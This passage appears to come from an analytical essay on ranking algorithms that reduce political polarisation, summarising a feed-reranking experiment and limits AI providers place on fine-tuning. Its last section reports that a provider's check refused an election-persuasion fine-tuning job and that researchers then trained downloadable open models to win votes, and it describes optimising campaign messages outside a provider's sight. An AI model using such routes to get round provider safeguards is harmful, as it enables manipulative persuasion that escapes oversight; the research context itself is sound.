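A more direct way to limit divisive content is to require approval from people who usually disagree with each other. X's Community Notes, which attaches corrections to posts, takes roughly this approach, generally showing a note only if people with different rating histories find it helpful. A platform could similarly rank posts by the lower of two groups' approval rates instead of the average.

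| Post | Approval in group A | Approval in group B | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on group B's politicians | 80% | 5% | 42.5% | 5% |
| Plan to repair local roads | 45% | 35% | 40% | 35% |
| Post blaming newcomers for long waits | 60% | 50% | 55% | 50% |

Ranking by the average puts the attack above the road plan, and ranking by the lower figure reverses their order. Both rankings put the post about newcomers first, because the people it blames belong to neither group. Cross-group approval reduces hostility only between the groups the platform measures. It can also bury a minority's accurate complaint about how the majority treats it. A campaign that aims to rally one side has little reason to adopt cross-group approval, so it is mainly a tool for platforms.

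Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested a related approach, judging posts by their content instead of by who approves of them. They built a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X as they loaded, without the company's cooperation. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four counted as polarising. Before the experiment changed the feeds, about one post in ten met this standard.

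The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days of normal use, one randomly chosen group had polarising posts pushed far down their feeds and another had extra ones added. Each group had a control group whose feeds were not altered. Participants rated their warmth toward supporters of the other party from 0 to 100.

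| | Fewer polarising posts | More polarising posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure compared with the control group | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth, in surveys within the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, in surveys within the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |

The changes in warmth are small, but Piccardi and colleagues calculate that they equal about three years of the long-term change in how Americans feel about the other party. Random assignment and the opposite effects of the two treatments are convincing evidence that the treatments caused the changes. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 for the gain in warmth after the experiment. The effects on anger had disappeared by the final survey.

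Piccardi and colleagues found that demoting polarising posts had no significant effect on engagement, which suggests that a platform could do this without losing much engagement, but the study was too small to rule out a loss that would matter to a platform. People who saw fewer polarising posts reshared 0.46% of posts and liked 4.15%, compared with 0.74% and 4.96% in the control group. These differences could be due to chance, but if they are real, the platform would lose more than a third of its reshares. However, polarising posts got no more engagement than other political posts in this sample, so replacing them with milder political posts might reduce engagement very little.

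This kind of ranking also requires someone to decide which views to demote. Opposing a bipartisan deal is an ordinary political position, and a dissident may have good reason to distrust the other side. Requiring four of the eight features makes the system less likely to demote a post for one such opinion. But people could also avoid demotion by limiting their posts to three features. The experiment couldn't show whether they would, because the extension changed only what participants saw and gave people writing posts no reason to change them.

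### Limits set by AI providers

Companies that sell access to language models can refuse to let customers optimise the models for certain purposes. A usage rule against political campaigning relies on the company noticing violations. A check on training jobs is easier to enforce because the customer has to hand over the training data.

El and Zou ran into such a check when they tried to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini through the company's paid service, in addition to their two open models. OpenAI's system rejected the election job as unsafe but accepted the jobs for sales pitches and social media posts. With one training method, the sales version beat the original model in about 58% of comparisons. El and Zou report only win rates for these versions, so it is unknown whether the models also became less truthful.

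OpenAI's check depended on the subject rather than the type of harm. It blocked training on campaign speeches, where populist language is lawful, but allowed training on sales pitches, where misrepresentation can break consumer law. A ban on a whole subject is simple to apply and doesn't require a judge model to recognise deception. But it also blocks harmless and useful work, in this case a test of how OpenAI's own model would change if someone optimised it for votes.

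Despite the refusal, El and Zou trained models to win votes, using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which anyone can download. Each training run took one or two hours on a single high-end graphics processor, which costs a few dollars to rent for that long. Developers can't inspect or refuse further training of a model once they have released it this way, and a licence that forbids political use is hard to enforce against someone who runs the model privately.

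Checks on training also miss optimisation that happens outside the model. A campaign can ask an ordinary chatbot for twelve fundraising emails, test them on part of its mailing list and send the winner to the rest. It can then paste the winner into its next request and ask for twelve more like it. The provider would see routine writing requests, but not the donation figures the campaign used to pick each winner.
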